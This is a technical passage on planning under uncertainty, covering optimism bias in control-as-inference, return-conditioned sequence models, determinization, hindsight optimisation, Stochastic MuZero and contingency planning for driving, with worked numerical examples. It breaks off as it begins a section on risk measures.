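Suppose one action gives a sure reward of 1. Another gives +5 with probability 0.3 and −5 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 5 = −2. With a reward weight of 1, joint MAP gives the sure action a value of 1 and the gamble a value of 5 + ln 0.3 = 3.80. Marginal MAP also counts the losing outcome, but exp(−5) is so small that the gamble's value is still 3.80, so both methods choose the gamble.

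Planning inference also chooses it, because in a single decision there is nothing to react to and its value equals that of marginal MAP. For small λ, this value is approximately

E[R] + (λ/2) × Var(R),

so the reward weight acts as a taste for risk. As λ shrinks to zero, marginal MAP approaches the expected reward of −2 and rejects the gamble. The switch happens at about λ = 0.26.

Joint MAP assigns an outcome the value R + (ln P)/λ, so a small λ makes the penalty for improbability very large. A third action could give 3 or 4 with equal probability, which is always better than the sure reward of 1.

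| Reward weight λ | Gamble: joint MAP | Gamble: marginal MAP | Reward of 3 or 4: joint MAP | Reward of 3 or 4: marginal MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.31 | 3.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.69 | 3.54 |
| 0.1 | −7.04 | −0.84 | −2.93 | 3.51 |

The sure action scores 1 in every row. At λ = 0.1, joint MAP correctly rejects the gamble, but it also ranks a reward of 1 above a reward of at least 3 because the first is exactly predictable. It makes this mistake whenever λ is below 0.23. No single reward weight fixes both problems in general, because the log-probability penalty depends on how finely the model divides outcomes. If an action leads to ten equally likely states that each give a reward of 3, joint MAP with a reward weight of 1 values it at 3 + ln 0.1 = 0.70 and again chooses the sure reward of 1.

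### How much randomness it takes to matter

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested these differences on 5,000 random decision problems that were small enough to compute the exact values. Each problem gave an all-or-nothing reward at the last step, and the level of randomness ranged from 0 (deterministic) to 1 (every outcome equally likely). They included *value belief propagation*, their approximate method for planning inference, which passes messages between the variables of the problem.

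When randomness was high, value belief propagation chose better actions than exact joint MAP and exact marginal MAP, although it is approximate. When randomness was low, the two exact methods did better. So in a nearly deterministic environment, a planner can choose better actions by computing the wrong quantity accurately than by roughly approximating the right one.

They also used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, each with 10 problems of increasing difficulty. In the four domains with a randomness level below 0.05, the new method was competitive with the best existing ones. In the other two, Game of Life (0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23), it clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, a strong planner that approximates marginal MAP. The new method's largest lead in the synthetic problems came at higher randomness levels than any of these, so the competition results only partly support its advantage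 in very random environments.

Marginal MAP is also weak because it cannot react to events. In a task where the agent could give up reward to change the environment so that it needed to react less, a version of SOGBOFA-LC did so and scored 0.33, while value belief propagation did not and scored 1.

### Keeping the odds fixed

Many planners use a version of inference known as *control as inference*. It adds an imaginary observation that every step was "optimal", which is more likely when the reward is high, and then asks which actions and states best explain it. For the gamble with a reward weight of 1, the probability of winning given this observation is

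0.3e⁵ / (0.3e⁵ + 0.7e⁻⁵) = 0.9999.

Conditioning on reaching a goal favours trajectories in which chance events happen to bring the goal about, as *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this optimism as an artefact of exact inference, which gives risk-seeking policies when the dynamics are random.

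The usual fix is to let inference change the probabilities of actions but not those of outcomes. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), without this restriction the inferred dynamics shift probability towards high-value states. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues reach the same restriction by penalising any departure from the true dynamics. The penalty is divided by λ, so it becomes infinite as λ goes to zero.

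*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) avoids the problem by inferring a policy instead of a trajectory. It weights each policy by exp(J), where J is the policy's expected return, whereas control as inference averages the exponential of each possible return. For a single decision, the two methods differ only in whether they average before or after taking the exponential. Tolpin's weights for the gamble and the sure reward are e⁻² (0.14) and e¹ (2.7), so the agent gambles 5% of the time. With control as inference, the weights are 44.5 and 2.7, and it gambles 94% of the time.

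Tolpin's method estimates J from simulated rollouts, so a lucky rollout can still make a policy look better than it is. To reduce this effect, he uses common random numbers for the policies he compares.

### Choosing the luckiest rollout

The planning algorithm in *VJEPA*, where Huang draws one random rollout per candidate and keeps the cheapest, can make the same mistake without any inference. Suppose one plan has a sure cost of 1, and ten risky plans each cost 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The algorithm picks a risky plan if any of the ten happens to draw a 0, which has probability

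1 − (1/2)¹⁰ = 99.9%.

The chosen plan then appears to have a cost of 0, but its average cost is 2. A planner that used the mean cost of each plan would always choose the plan with the certain cost.

Averaging over more rollouts corrects this. With 16 rollouts per plan, a risky plan's average cost is below 1 only if at most three of its rollouts have a cost of 4, which has a probability of 1.06%. The probability that this happens for at least one of the ten risky plans is about 10%. With 64 rollouts per plan, that probability falls to about one in 8,000.

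The number of rollouts a planner needs also depends on how many plans it compares.

| Rollouts per plan | A risky plan looks best, 10 risky plans | A risky plan looks best, 1,000 risky plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | practically always |
| 16 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 0.01% | 1.2% |

A wider search usually helps, but here it gives the planner more chances to find a lucky draw. Refinement can worsen the problem. Suppose a cross-entropy planner draws 300 candidates, half with the sure cost of 1 and half risky, and scores each with one rollout. About 75 risky candidates will score 0, so all 10 elites will be risky, and the next round will search around them.

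Common random numbers also help here, because when ten risky plans succeed and fail in the same rollouts, the planner has one chance to make an error instead of ten. With one rollout, the error rate falls from 99.9% to 50%, and with 16 rollouts it falls from 10% to about 1%.

### The optimizer's curse

The choice of the luckiest rollout is an example of the *optimizer's curse*, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. Suppose Ĵᵢ is an estimate of the cost of plan i, and each estimate is right on average. The lowest estimate is still too low on average:

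E[minᵢ Ĵᵢ] ≤ minᵢ Jᵢ.

The planner is more likely to choose a plan if an error made it look better than it is. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions chosen to minimise average loss on a dataset, which look better on that dataset than they will on new data.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the bias when a program proposes several changes and keeps the one that measures best. If the measurements have no error shared by all candidates, the best of K exceeds its true value by an average of

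(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the spread of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

The risky plans are all equally good, so h² is zero, and with 16 rollouts σ is 0.5. The lowest estimated cost among ten risky plans will therefore be about 2 − 0.77 = 1.23. Among 1,000 it will be about 0.38, which is well below the sure cost of 1.

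The bias is larger when a planner replaces its current plan only if a new one scores better. Suppose a single new plan is actually worse by one standard error. It will score better 16% of the time, and its measured advantage will then overstate the true difference by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

A planner does better to retest several of the leading plans on fresh rollouts than to retest only the one it chose. Retesting only the chosen plan reveals the bias after the planner has already discarded the better plan. A search can exploit errors in the world model in much the same way, and extra rollouts cannot correct those errors.

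### Sequence models that ask for a high return

Some agents learn from recorded trajectories the way language models learn from text. The *Decision Transformer*, from 2021, learns to predict the next action from the past states and actions, the current state, and the *return*, which is the total reward still to come. To use it, we state a high return, and the model outputs the actions that went with that return in the data. The *Trajectory Transformer* models states, actions and rewards as one sequence, then uses beam search to keep the continuations with the highest predicted returns.

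Neither approach separates skill from luck. If a model has learned the data perfectly, then the probability of action a in state s, given a requested return G, is

p(a | s, G) = p(a | s) × p(G | s, a) / p(G | s).

The formula favours actions that sometimes lead to exactly G, regardless of their other outcomes. In the example above, if the data contain the gamble and the sure reward equally often and we request a return of 5, the model always chooses the gamble.

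Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar choice between two actions. The first is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second is worth 6 or 4 with equal probability. The second action is better on average (5 against 0) and in the worst case. The Decision Transformer chooses the first action if we request the highest return in the data. The beam search also chooses it, because the predicted trajectory with the highest return includes the +10 outcome.

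Asking for a lower return does not always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a game in which one action always gives 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A model trained on equal numbers of each and asked for a return of 1 takes the bad action a third of the time, so it averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. More data would not fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of a 5-million-frame dataset did not improve the return-conditioned agent.

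Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome if and only if knowing that the outcome occurred does not change the probabilities of the next states, given the actions. A return of 5 fails this test in the gamble, because knowing that it occurred raises the probability of winning from 0.3 to 1.

### What happened on the road

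Villaflor and colleagues tested these models in a simple driving task. A car follows another for 10 seconds and earns reward for distance travelled, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. The leading car is equally likely to brake hard at the last possible moment or to speed away, and the following car cannot tell in advance which it will do.

| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
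| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best data-collecting controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, request tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Separate models of the driver and the world | 78.5 | 100% |
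| Best data-collecting controller | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. It did much better with a hand-tuned target, but the tuning required trials in the task itself. The more aggressive beam search crashed more often than the default search because it had more freedom to find a trajectory in which both cars continued at full speed.

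In the next-to-last row, Villaflor and colleagues train one model of the driver's possible behaviors and another of the world's possible responses. Each model has up to 16 settings that stay fixed over the whole horizon, so the planner can simulate every combination, at most 256. The planner can choose only the behavior, and it picks the one whose worst response is least bad.

The advantage was smaller in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. On routes in a town absent from the training data, the method completed 96.3% of runs, compared with 89.0% for the Trajectory Transformer and 96.0% for the tuned Decision Transformer. Implicit Q-learning, which learns values instead of conditioning on returns, completed 99.0%. Planning for the worst response ignores how likely each response is, so the car would drive just as cautiously even if the leading car braked only once in a million trips,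 as long as the model included that response.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, replaces the return in the request with an average. It first sorts recorded trajectories into groups, training the group labels so that they don't help predict the next state once the state and action are known. A label can then reflect what the agent did but not whether it was lucky. ESPER gives each trajectory the average return of its group, and the agent learns to choose actions based on that average. In the gambling game, ESPER groups trajectories by action, so the bad action is assigned its average return of −2.5 even in trajectories where it gave a reward of 1.

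The best possible average score in each task is 1. ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling game, compared with −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. In 2048, it scored 0.81, against 0.57 for the Decision Transformer and 0.70 for Conservative Q-Learning, which learns cautious estimates of action values. In Connect Four, ESPER scored 0.99, while the paper reports the Decision Transformer's score as 0.8 in one place and at most 0.2 in another. Paster and colleagues note that the grouping needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and that its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

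Other fixes follow the same principle. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang and Schuurmans, 2022) conditions the agent on information about the future but excludes whatever comes from the environment's randomness. Its agents did significantly better than the Decision Transformer where rewards and transitions were highly random. *ACT* (2023) conditions on an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average, instead of on the return of one trajectory.

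### When imitating success is safe

Despite these failures, conditioning on success can be safe in some cases. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) considers an agent that imitates the actions from successful trajectories, where success is a yes-or-no event and the true objective. He proves that exact imitation never lowers the success rate. The policy hardly changes when the actions have similar chances of success.

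For rewards that are not yes-or-no, Russo rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to the rescaled reward. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the sure reward of 1 is labelled a success 60% of the time, and the gamble 30% of the time. If the data contain both equally, the imitating agent gambles with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 1/3, and its average reward rises from −0.5 to 0. If only a reward of 5 counts as success, the agent always gambles, and its average falls to −2.

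A high threshold can speed up learning, but one set too high can make the agent less likely to choose the best option. In Russo's example, an agent starts by choosing at random among 100 options. One has a mean reward of 0.9, and its rewards stay close to that value. The other 99 have a mean of 0.5, with rewards mostly near 0 or 1. Suppose for simplicity that those 99 all follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5. The good option then exceeds 0.8 in 92% of trials and each of the others in 30%, so imitating trials above 0.8 raises the probability of choosing the good option from 1% to 3%, compared with 1.8% under Russo's conversion. With a threshold of 0.99, the good option succeeds in 1.5% of trials and each of the others in 6.4%, so the probability of choosing the good option falls to about 0.2%.

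Repeating the safe version converges to the best policy among the actions that the initial policy sometimes takes, as Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. In our example, each update doubles the odds of the sure reward, and after ten updates the agent gambles about 0.1% of the time. An action that the initial policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

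### Diffusion planners

Diffusion planners can make the same mistake when they generate states and actions together, because guidance towards high reward can then change the states as well as the actions. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) reports that a joint model produced overly optimistic sequences in a task where an agent searches an area and has to balance exploring new places against using what it already knows. The paper fixes this by generating only the actions, conditioned on the agent's current belief state, and guiding them with a separate estimate of the return.

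*RS-Diffuser* (2026) keeps the generated states but changes how the planner scores them. One model generates future state sequences, another infers the actions that connect the states, and a critic predicts the distribution of returns for each candidate. The critic can therefore give a low score to a plan that only occasionally ends well. Each generated sequence is still one possible future, so a plan that includes a lucky transition gets a low score only if the critic has learned how often that transition fails.

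## Replanning and plans that depend on what happens

Planning on a single predicted future often works because the planner can soon revise its plan. With model predictive control, a wrong prediction matters only until the next observation.

Suppose a robot approaches a target in ten steps, and each step adds a random drift with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the robot plans all ten moves at the start and never corrects them, the drifts add up to a final error with a standard deviation of 0.32. If it replans after every step, each new plan corrects the earlier drift, so only the last drift remains and the standard deviation of the error is 0.1. In a linear system with quadratic costs, replanning after every step is optimal even though each plan ignores the noise.

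Huang's navigation robot could not correct itself in this way, because it chose its steering once, before moving. A robot that could steer again halfway would probably have a collision rate below the 56% he measured for the mean planner. Replanning fails when the surprise comes too late to correct for, or when the best action looks wasteful in each future considered alone but reveals useful information or keeps an option open.

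### A car that may cut in

Suppose we are driving on a motorway, and a car in the next lane will cut in ahead of us with probability 0.3. Braking now has a penalty of 3 for lost time and discomfort, and a collision has a penalty of 20. Slowing slightly for one step has a penalty of 0.5, lets us see whether the other car is cutting in, and leaves room to brake afterwards for the same penalty of 3. If we keep our speed, we see the cut-in too late to avoid a collision.

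| Plan | Cost if the car cuts in | Cost if it does not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Brake now | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow slightly, then brake in any case | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Slow slightly, then brake only if the car cuts in | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

A planner that uses only the most likely future assumes the other car stays in its lane, so the planner keeps its speed. A planner that samples a thousand futures and looks for the best *open-loop* plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, brakes at once. The last row shows a *contingent* plan, in which the second action depends on what we observe. Its cost is less than half that of the best fixed plan.

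Slowing slightly is never the best action in a future we already know. If we knew the car would cut in, we would brake immediately, at a cost of 3 instead of 3.5, and if we knew it would not, we would incur no cost. A planner that considers one future at a time therefore never slows slightly, even though that is the best first action whenever the probability of a cut-in is between about 3% and 83%. Knowing in advance whether the car would cut in would reduce the expected cost from 3 to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so that information would be worth up to 2.1.

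The result changes if we can still brake safely one step later. The planner that uses the likeliest future then keeps its speed, sees the cut-in if it happens, replans and brakes, for an expected cost of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If late braking works only with probability r, the expected cost is

0.3 × (3r + 20(1 − r)) = 6 − 5.1r.

This is lower than the contingent plan's 1.4 only if late braking works more than about 90% of the time.

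Planning with many sampled futures can even do worse than planning with one. Suppose late braking always works but carries a penalty of 3.2. Braking now is the best fixed plan, with a penalty of 3, so a planner that weighs all the futures but commits to fixed actions brakes every time. A planner that uses one future and replans brakes only if it needs to, so its expected penalty is only 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96. Replanning does not fix the first planner's excess caution, because that planner brakes before it learns whether it needed to. In a test by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, a planner gave up reward to avoid having to react, even though it replanned.

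### Determinization in planning competitions

*Determinization* replaces a random environment with a deterministic one, so that a fast conventional planner can search it. The program FF-Replan, described by Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), made the idea popular by winning the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. It removes the probabilities from the problem and calls FF, an existing deterministic planner, to find a complete plan. It follows the plan until it reaches a state the plan did not predict, then calls FF again from there.

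The winning version kept only the most probable outcome of each action. A later version turned every possible outcome into a separate action, so FF could choose each action's outcome as well as the action itself. The table shows how many of 30 trials each version completed on some of the 2004 problems.

| Problem | What can go wrong | Likeliest outcome only | All outcomes | Best other program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
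| Boxworld (deliveries) | The truck reaches the wrong city | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Air travel | Each journey needs a step that rarely succeeds | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moving two disks at once can end the game | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Tyres | A flat tyre with no spare ends the trip | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks | A block can destroy the table or the tower | 3 | 5 | 0 |

In Boxworld, a truck that reaches the wrong city can drive on, so replanning fixes every mistake. In the air travel problem, the most likely result of trying to complete a journey is that nothing happens. A planner that keeps only that result finds no way to arrive anywhere. The version that keeps all outcomes plans as if the first attempt will work, then replans and tries again if it doesn't, which is the right strategy.

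Yoon and colleagues also ran both versions on the 2006 competition's problems. Averaged over the nine domains, the version that used all outcomes completed 77% of trials, the official winner 54%, and the version that used only the most likely outcome 41%. The all-outcomes version beat the winner in eight domains. Yoon and colleagues attributed this to the speed of deterministic planners and to competition problems that seldom tested reasoning about chance. FF-Replan's plans could also be long. In the 2006 Blocksworld domain, for example, another program solved every problem with about half as many actions.

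This success led some people to suggest that replanning might be enough for probabilistic planning in general. In response, *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) described a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems on which replanning does badly. Later competitions moved towards such problems.

The tyre problem shows the difficulty. Suppose each road gives the car a flat tyre with probability 0.2, and the car can continue only from a town that has a spare. A short route passes through two towns without spares, so the trip succeeds with probability 0.8² = 0.64. A longer route has a spare in every town and always succeeds. Both versions of FF-Replan take the short route. The version that uses only the most likely outcome leaves flat tyres out of its model, and the version that uses all outcomes includes them but relies on luck to avoid them. Once the car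 has a flat tyre in a town without a spare, replanning cannot help. If the short route had ten such towns, only 11% of trips would succeed.

The tutorial *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists dead ends, safety, lost opportunities and the computing power needed during execution among the drawbacks of replanning. Its motivating example is a rover with limited power. A rover that has used up its power on a failed drive cannot get that power back by replanning.

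Yoon and colleagues tried a partial remedy called *policy rollout*. For each possible first action, the planner simulates a random outcome, lets FF-Replan choose all the later actions, and averages the cost over many such simulations. This substantially improved the results on the 2006 version of the exploding blocks problem.

Policy rollout would also solve the cut-in example. The simulated replanner would collide in 30% of the simulations that start by keeping speed, for an average of 6. In those that start by slowing slightly, it would brake only if the other car's behavior made that necessary, for an average of 1.4. Sampling the outcome of one step and then reacting sensibly is enough here, even though the replanner uses one future at a time.

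### Planning as if the future were known

*Hindsight optimisation* draws many complete futures at random, fixing in advance how every chance event will turn out in each, and finds the best plan for each future. It then gives each possible first action its average cost across these futures. Because the futures are drawn at random, the planner cannot pick a lucky one, as FF-Replan with all outcomes can.

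Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) reported in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* that their planner outperformed FF-Replan and several other probabilistic planners on many problems. Their planner has to solve a separate planning problem for every sampled future. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues write in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning* that the method takes a great deal of computation.

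The method has an error that more samples do not remove. Each plan knows the future it is planning for, but the real agent has to choose its later actions without that knowledge. If C(a, ω) is the cost of plan a in future ω, then

E[minₐ C(a, ω)] ≤ minₐ E[C(a, ω)].

The left side is the cost when the plan can depend on the future, and the right side is the cost of the best fixed plan. In the cut-in example, these are 0.9 and 3. The best contingent plan has a cost of 1.4, which is between the two because the plan can depend only on information that will be available when it is carried out.

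Hindsight optimisation gets the original cut-in example right because slowing slightly does reveal what the other car is doing. Now suppose we could also ease off behind a lorry, which costs 0.4 and leaves room to brake but blocks our view. The true cost is 0.4 + 3 = 3.4, because at the next step we know no more than before and have to brake. Hindsight optimisation values it at 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, which is lower than the 1.4 for slowing slightly in full view. If easing off is still possible at the next step, the planner will ease off again for the same reason, and may keep doing so until it runs out of room.

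Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues showed that a planner can compute an upper limit on the hindsight value without sampling. Their own estimate for problems with many variables is also optimistic, but they proved that it is at least as close to the true value as that limit.

### Chance nodes

A search tree can represent both the agent's choices and the events it does not control. At a *decision node*, the agent picks an action. At a *chance node*, the environment picks an outcome, and the value of the node is the average over outcomes. For a planner that minimises cost, the value of a state s is

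V(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each next state has its own minimum inside V(s′), so the later actions can differ between outcomes. For the cut-in, the tree gives 6 for keeping speed, 3 for braking and 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.4 for slowing slightly.

The tree grows quickly. In backgammon, a player has about 20 legal moves on average and two dice have 21 distinct rolls, which makes about 420 combinations per turn. Planners therefore often sample outcomes at the chance nodes instead of trying them all.

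Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2023), in *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, compared the two approaches in *EinStein würfelt nicht!*, a race game on a 5 × 5 board in which a die decides which piece the player can move. One program learned with chance nodes in its search. Another trained on games whose dice rolls were fixed in advance and visible to both players, so it could plan around them. The program with chance nodes did best, but the other still did well. The researchers say that known dice make the search tree much smaller, which could help in card games with many possible draws. But learning this way may not converge to the best strategy for the real game.

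### From MuZero to Stochastic MuZero

MuZero predicts a single next latent state for each action and has no chance nodes, which suits deterministic games such as Go and chess. But 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles to merge them, adds a random tile after every move. The new tile appears on a random empty cell and is a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1 (Guei, 2023, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). With eight empty cells there are 16 possible outcomes, and even the most likely have a probability of about 11% each.

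*Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, by Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), describes an earlier planner that learned a discrete code for the different effects an action can have, and searched over both actions and codes. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, used a similar idea in Stochastic MuZero, which extends MuZero to random environments. Schrittwieser (2022), one of the program's developers, explains its design in a post with the same title.

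Stochastic MuZero splits each transition in two. The action first leads to an *afterstate*, the situation after the move but before any chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice. A chance outcome then turns the afterstate into the next state. The model has no built-in description of the chance events. During training, an encoder assigns one of a fixed set of labels to what happened next, and the model learns to predict the probability of each label from the afterstate. During search, the program chooses actions at decision nodes as MuZero does, and samples labels at chance nodes according to the learned probabilities.

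| Program | Model used for planning | Average score in 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Learned, one next state per action | about 300,000 |
| Stochastic MuZero | Learned, with chance outcomes | about 500,000 |
| AlphaZero | The real rules of the game | about 500,000 |

The gap between the first two rows is how much worse the learned model did in this game when it left out chance. With chance outcomes, it did about as well as the real rules. Guei's program did better, averaging 625,377. It learned values for patterns of tiles and searched with chance nodes using the real rules.

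In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero outperformed GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong conventional program that examines several million positions per move on average, while using a much smaller search. Its model learned a distribution with 21 outcomes, one for each distinct roll. The most likely roll has a probability of only 1 in 18, so a planner that used only the most likely future would prepare for the wrong roll almost every time. In Go, which has no chance events, the same model learned a single outcome per move and matched standard MuZero, so the ability to represent chance did not weaken its play.

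In *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of search to measure how difficult a game is. They trained a planner with decision and chance nodes on a puzzle where the player places randomly arriving blocks on a grid. The agent averaged 39 points when it held one block at a time, 4,126 when it could choose between two, and 6,544 with three, close to the cap of 6,750. A player with several blocks can wait for a better moment to place an awkward one, so an unlucky arrival does much less harm.

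### Why a model that sees only actions can be too optimistic

In random environments, a model that receives a starting state and a list of actions, as MuZero's does, can also predict the wrong average reward, even with unlimited training data. This happens because the agent in the data chose its later actions after seeing random outcomes. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or enter a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0.

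Suppose the agent that collected the data hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. Among the recorded hugs, the probability that the bear was a teddy is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The model therefore learns that entering the forest and hugging gives an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. In fact, an agent that decided in advance to hug whatever it met would average 0.25, and one that looked first and always chose correctly would average 0.5. Staying at home is better than either, but a planner that relies on the model enters the forest.

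Statisticians call this *confounding*, because the kind of bear influences both the action and the reward. The model predicts the reward that came with past hugs, but planning requires the reward that a hug would cause. Rezende and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model could learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy. The bias grows as the agent improves. An agent that hugged 99% of teddies and 1% of grizzlies would produce a model that predicts a reward of 0.985 for a hug.

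The same thing can happen with recorded driving. Suppose drivers brake in time in 95% of cut-ins and keep their speed otherwise. In recordings where the driver kept speed, the other car cut in only 2.1% of the time. A model that conditions only on actions would then predict a cost of 0.42 for keeping speed, although the true cost is 6.

The bias disappears if the agent that collects the data chooses its actions without looking at the state, but such an agent would need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. Rezende and colleagues instead add to the model the action the agent *intended* to take, which random exploration sometimes replaced with another. The model learns how likely each intention is and what reward follows from each pair of intended and executed actions. The intention works as a chance node with only one branch per action, however complicated the images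 are.

In the bear example, when the agent intends to hug, the bear is a teddy with probability 0.9. The planner can evaluate the policy of hugging after that intention and running otherwise, which gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. This is what the data-collecting agent earns in the forest, and it is below 0.6, so the planner correctly stays at home. But evaluating a policy that reacts to something the intention does not reveal requires new data.

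Rezende and colleagues tested models with and without the correction. On the bear task, a three-level search succeeded with the corrected model but failed with the uncorrected one. In MiniPacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts, using the uncorrected model led to visibly less reward. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right, the corrected model generated food at the end of about half its rollouts, as it should, while the uncorrected model generated it too often.

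MuZero's search nevertheless did surprisingly well on the bear task with an uncorrected model. Rezende and colleagues looked at the search trees and found several reasons:

- The predicted value after only the first action is correct, because the agent chose that action before meeting the bear. This value discourages the search from entering the forest at all.
- The learned policy steers the search towards actions the agent usually takes. If it usually stays at home, the search seldom explores the forest.
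- The search averages the values of all the positions it visits, so the correct early value keeps a noticeable weight unless the search is long.
- Adding chance nodes makes the search shallower, which increases its reliance on the correct early value, even if the model ignores the chance outcomes.

These effects make a short search safer than a long one, since the biased predictions begin at the second action. Replanning from real observations helps such a model because every new search starts with a correct first step. An agent that keeps retraining on its own experience also learns the forest's true value. But the gap between MuZero and Stochastic MuZero in 2048 suggests that these benefits do not make up for a missing model of chance.

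### Scenario trees and contingency planning for driving

A car chooses continuous steering and acceleration many times a second, so a full search tree is impractical. A *scenario tree* keeps only a few futures and lets the plan split once or twice. All the futures share the same actions, called the *trunk*, until the split, and then each has its own. *Contingency planning* often means a scenario tree with a single split.

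Let u be the actions in the trunk, vₖ the actions planned for future k, and πₖ the probability of that future. The planner minimises

c(u) + Σₖ πₖ Cₖ(u, vₖ)

over the trunk and all the branches together. The car executes only the beginning of the trunk, observes the traffic and builds a new tree. With 12 steps, two futures and a split after the third step, the planner chooses 3 + 2 × 9 = 21 actions instead of 12. This is a modest increase, and it allows an action in the trunk to be worthwhile because of what the branches can do later.

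The estimated cost depends on when the tree splits. If it splits immediately, each future gets its own first action, and the planner estimates a cost of 0.9 for the cut-in, the same as with perfect knowledge. The car cannot carry out this plan because it has to choose one first action. If the tree never splits, the best plan has a cost of 3. Splitting after one step gives the correct cost of 1.4, because that is when the car finds out what its neighbour is doing.

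In practice, the car may not be sure even then. Suppose that after slowing slightly, the car judges correctly with probability q whether the other car is cutting in, and brakes if it thinks so. The expected cost is

0.5 + 3 × (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)) + 20 × 0.3(1 − q) = 8.6 − 7.2q.

With q = 1 this is 1.4, and with q = 0.9 it is 2.12. Below about 78% accuracy, braking at once is better. A tree that assumes the observation always identifies the right future will still estimate 1.4 and choose to slow down. The planner therefore needs an estimate of how soon its observations will distinguish the futures. If the predicted positions of the other car in two equally likely futures are two standard deviations apart, a single observation identifies the right future 84% of the time. If they are four standard deviations apart, this rises to 98%.

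A learned world model can supply the branches if each one describes a consistent future, as in Huang's mixture over whole trajectories. If the model redraws the branch at every step, an observation at the split doesn't help predict what comes afterwards, so waiting to see has no value in the planner's calculations. The tree also has no plan for a future that the model left out. If the planner omits a rare swerve to save computation, the car has to rely on replanning when the swerve happens.

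A planner can use less computation by keeping one predicted future but forbidding actions that would leave no escape. In the cut-in example, the rule could be that the car must always be able to brake in time if its neighbour moves over. This rules out keeping speed, so a planner that uses the most likely future chooses between slowing slightly, at a cost of 0.5, and braking, at a cost of 3. It slows slightly and then replans, for an average cost of 1.4, the same as the contingent plan. But the rule ignores probability, so the car would also slow down for a neighbour with a one in a thousand chance of cutting in. That would cost about 0.5, while keeping its speed would cost 0.02 on average.

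## Risk measures and what they need from the predictive distribution

A planner can account for danger with a *risk measure* instead of ruling it out altogether, as the escape-route rule does. A risk measure turns the distribution of a plan's cost into one number and gives extra weight to the bad outcomes. To use one, a planner has to know how likely the bad outcomes are and how high their costs are.

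Suppose one plan always has a cost of 1, and another has a cost of 0 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05. The second plan's most likely cost is 0 and its average cost is 0.5, so a planner that minimizes either one chooses the second plan. But the average cost over the worst 10% of that plan's outcomes is 5, because half of them have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of 0. A planner that minimizes this average chooses the first plan.

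### Four ways to score a spread of costs

Let C be the total cost of a plan. Four criteria are common, and a planner can estimate each from M sampled futures:

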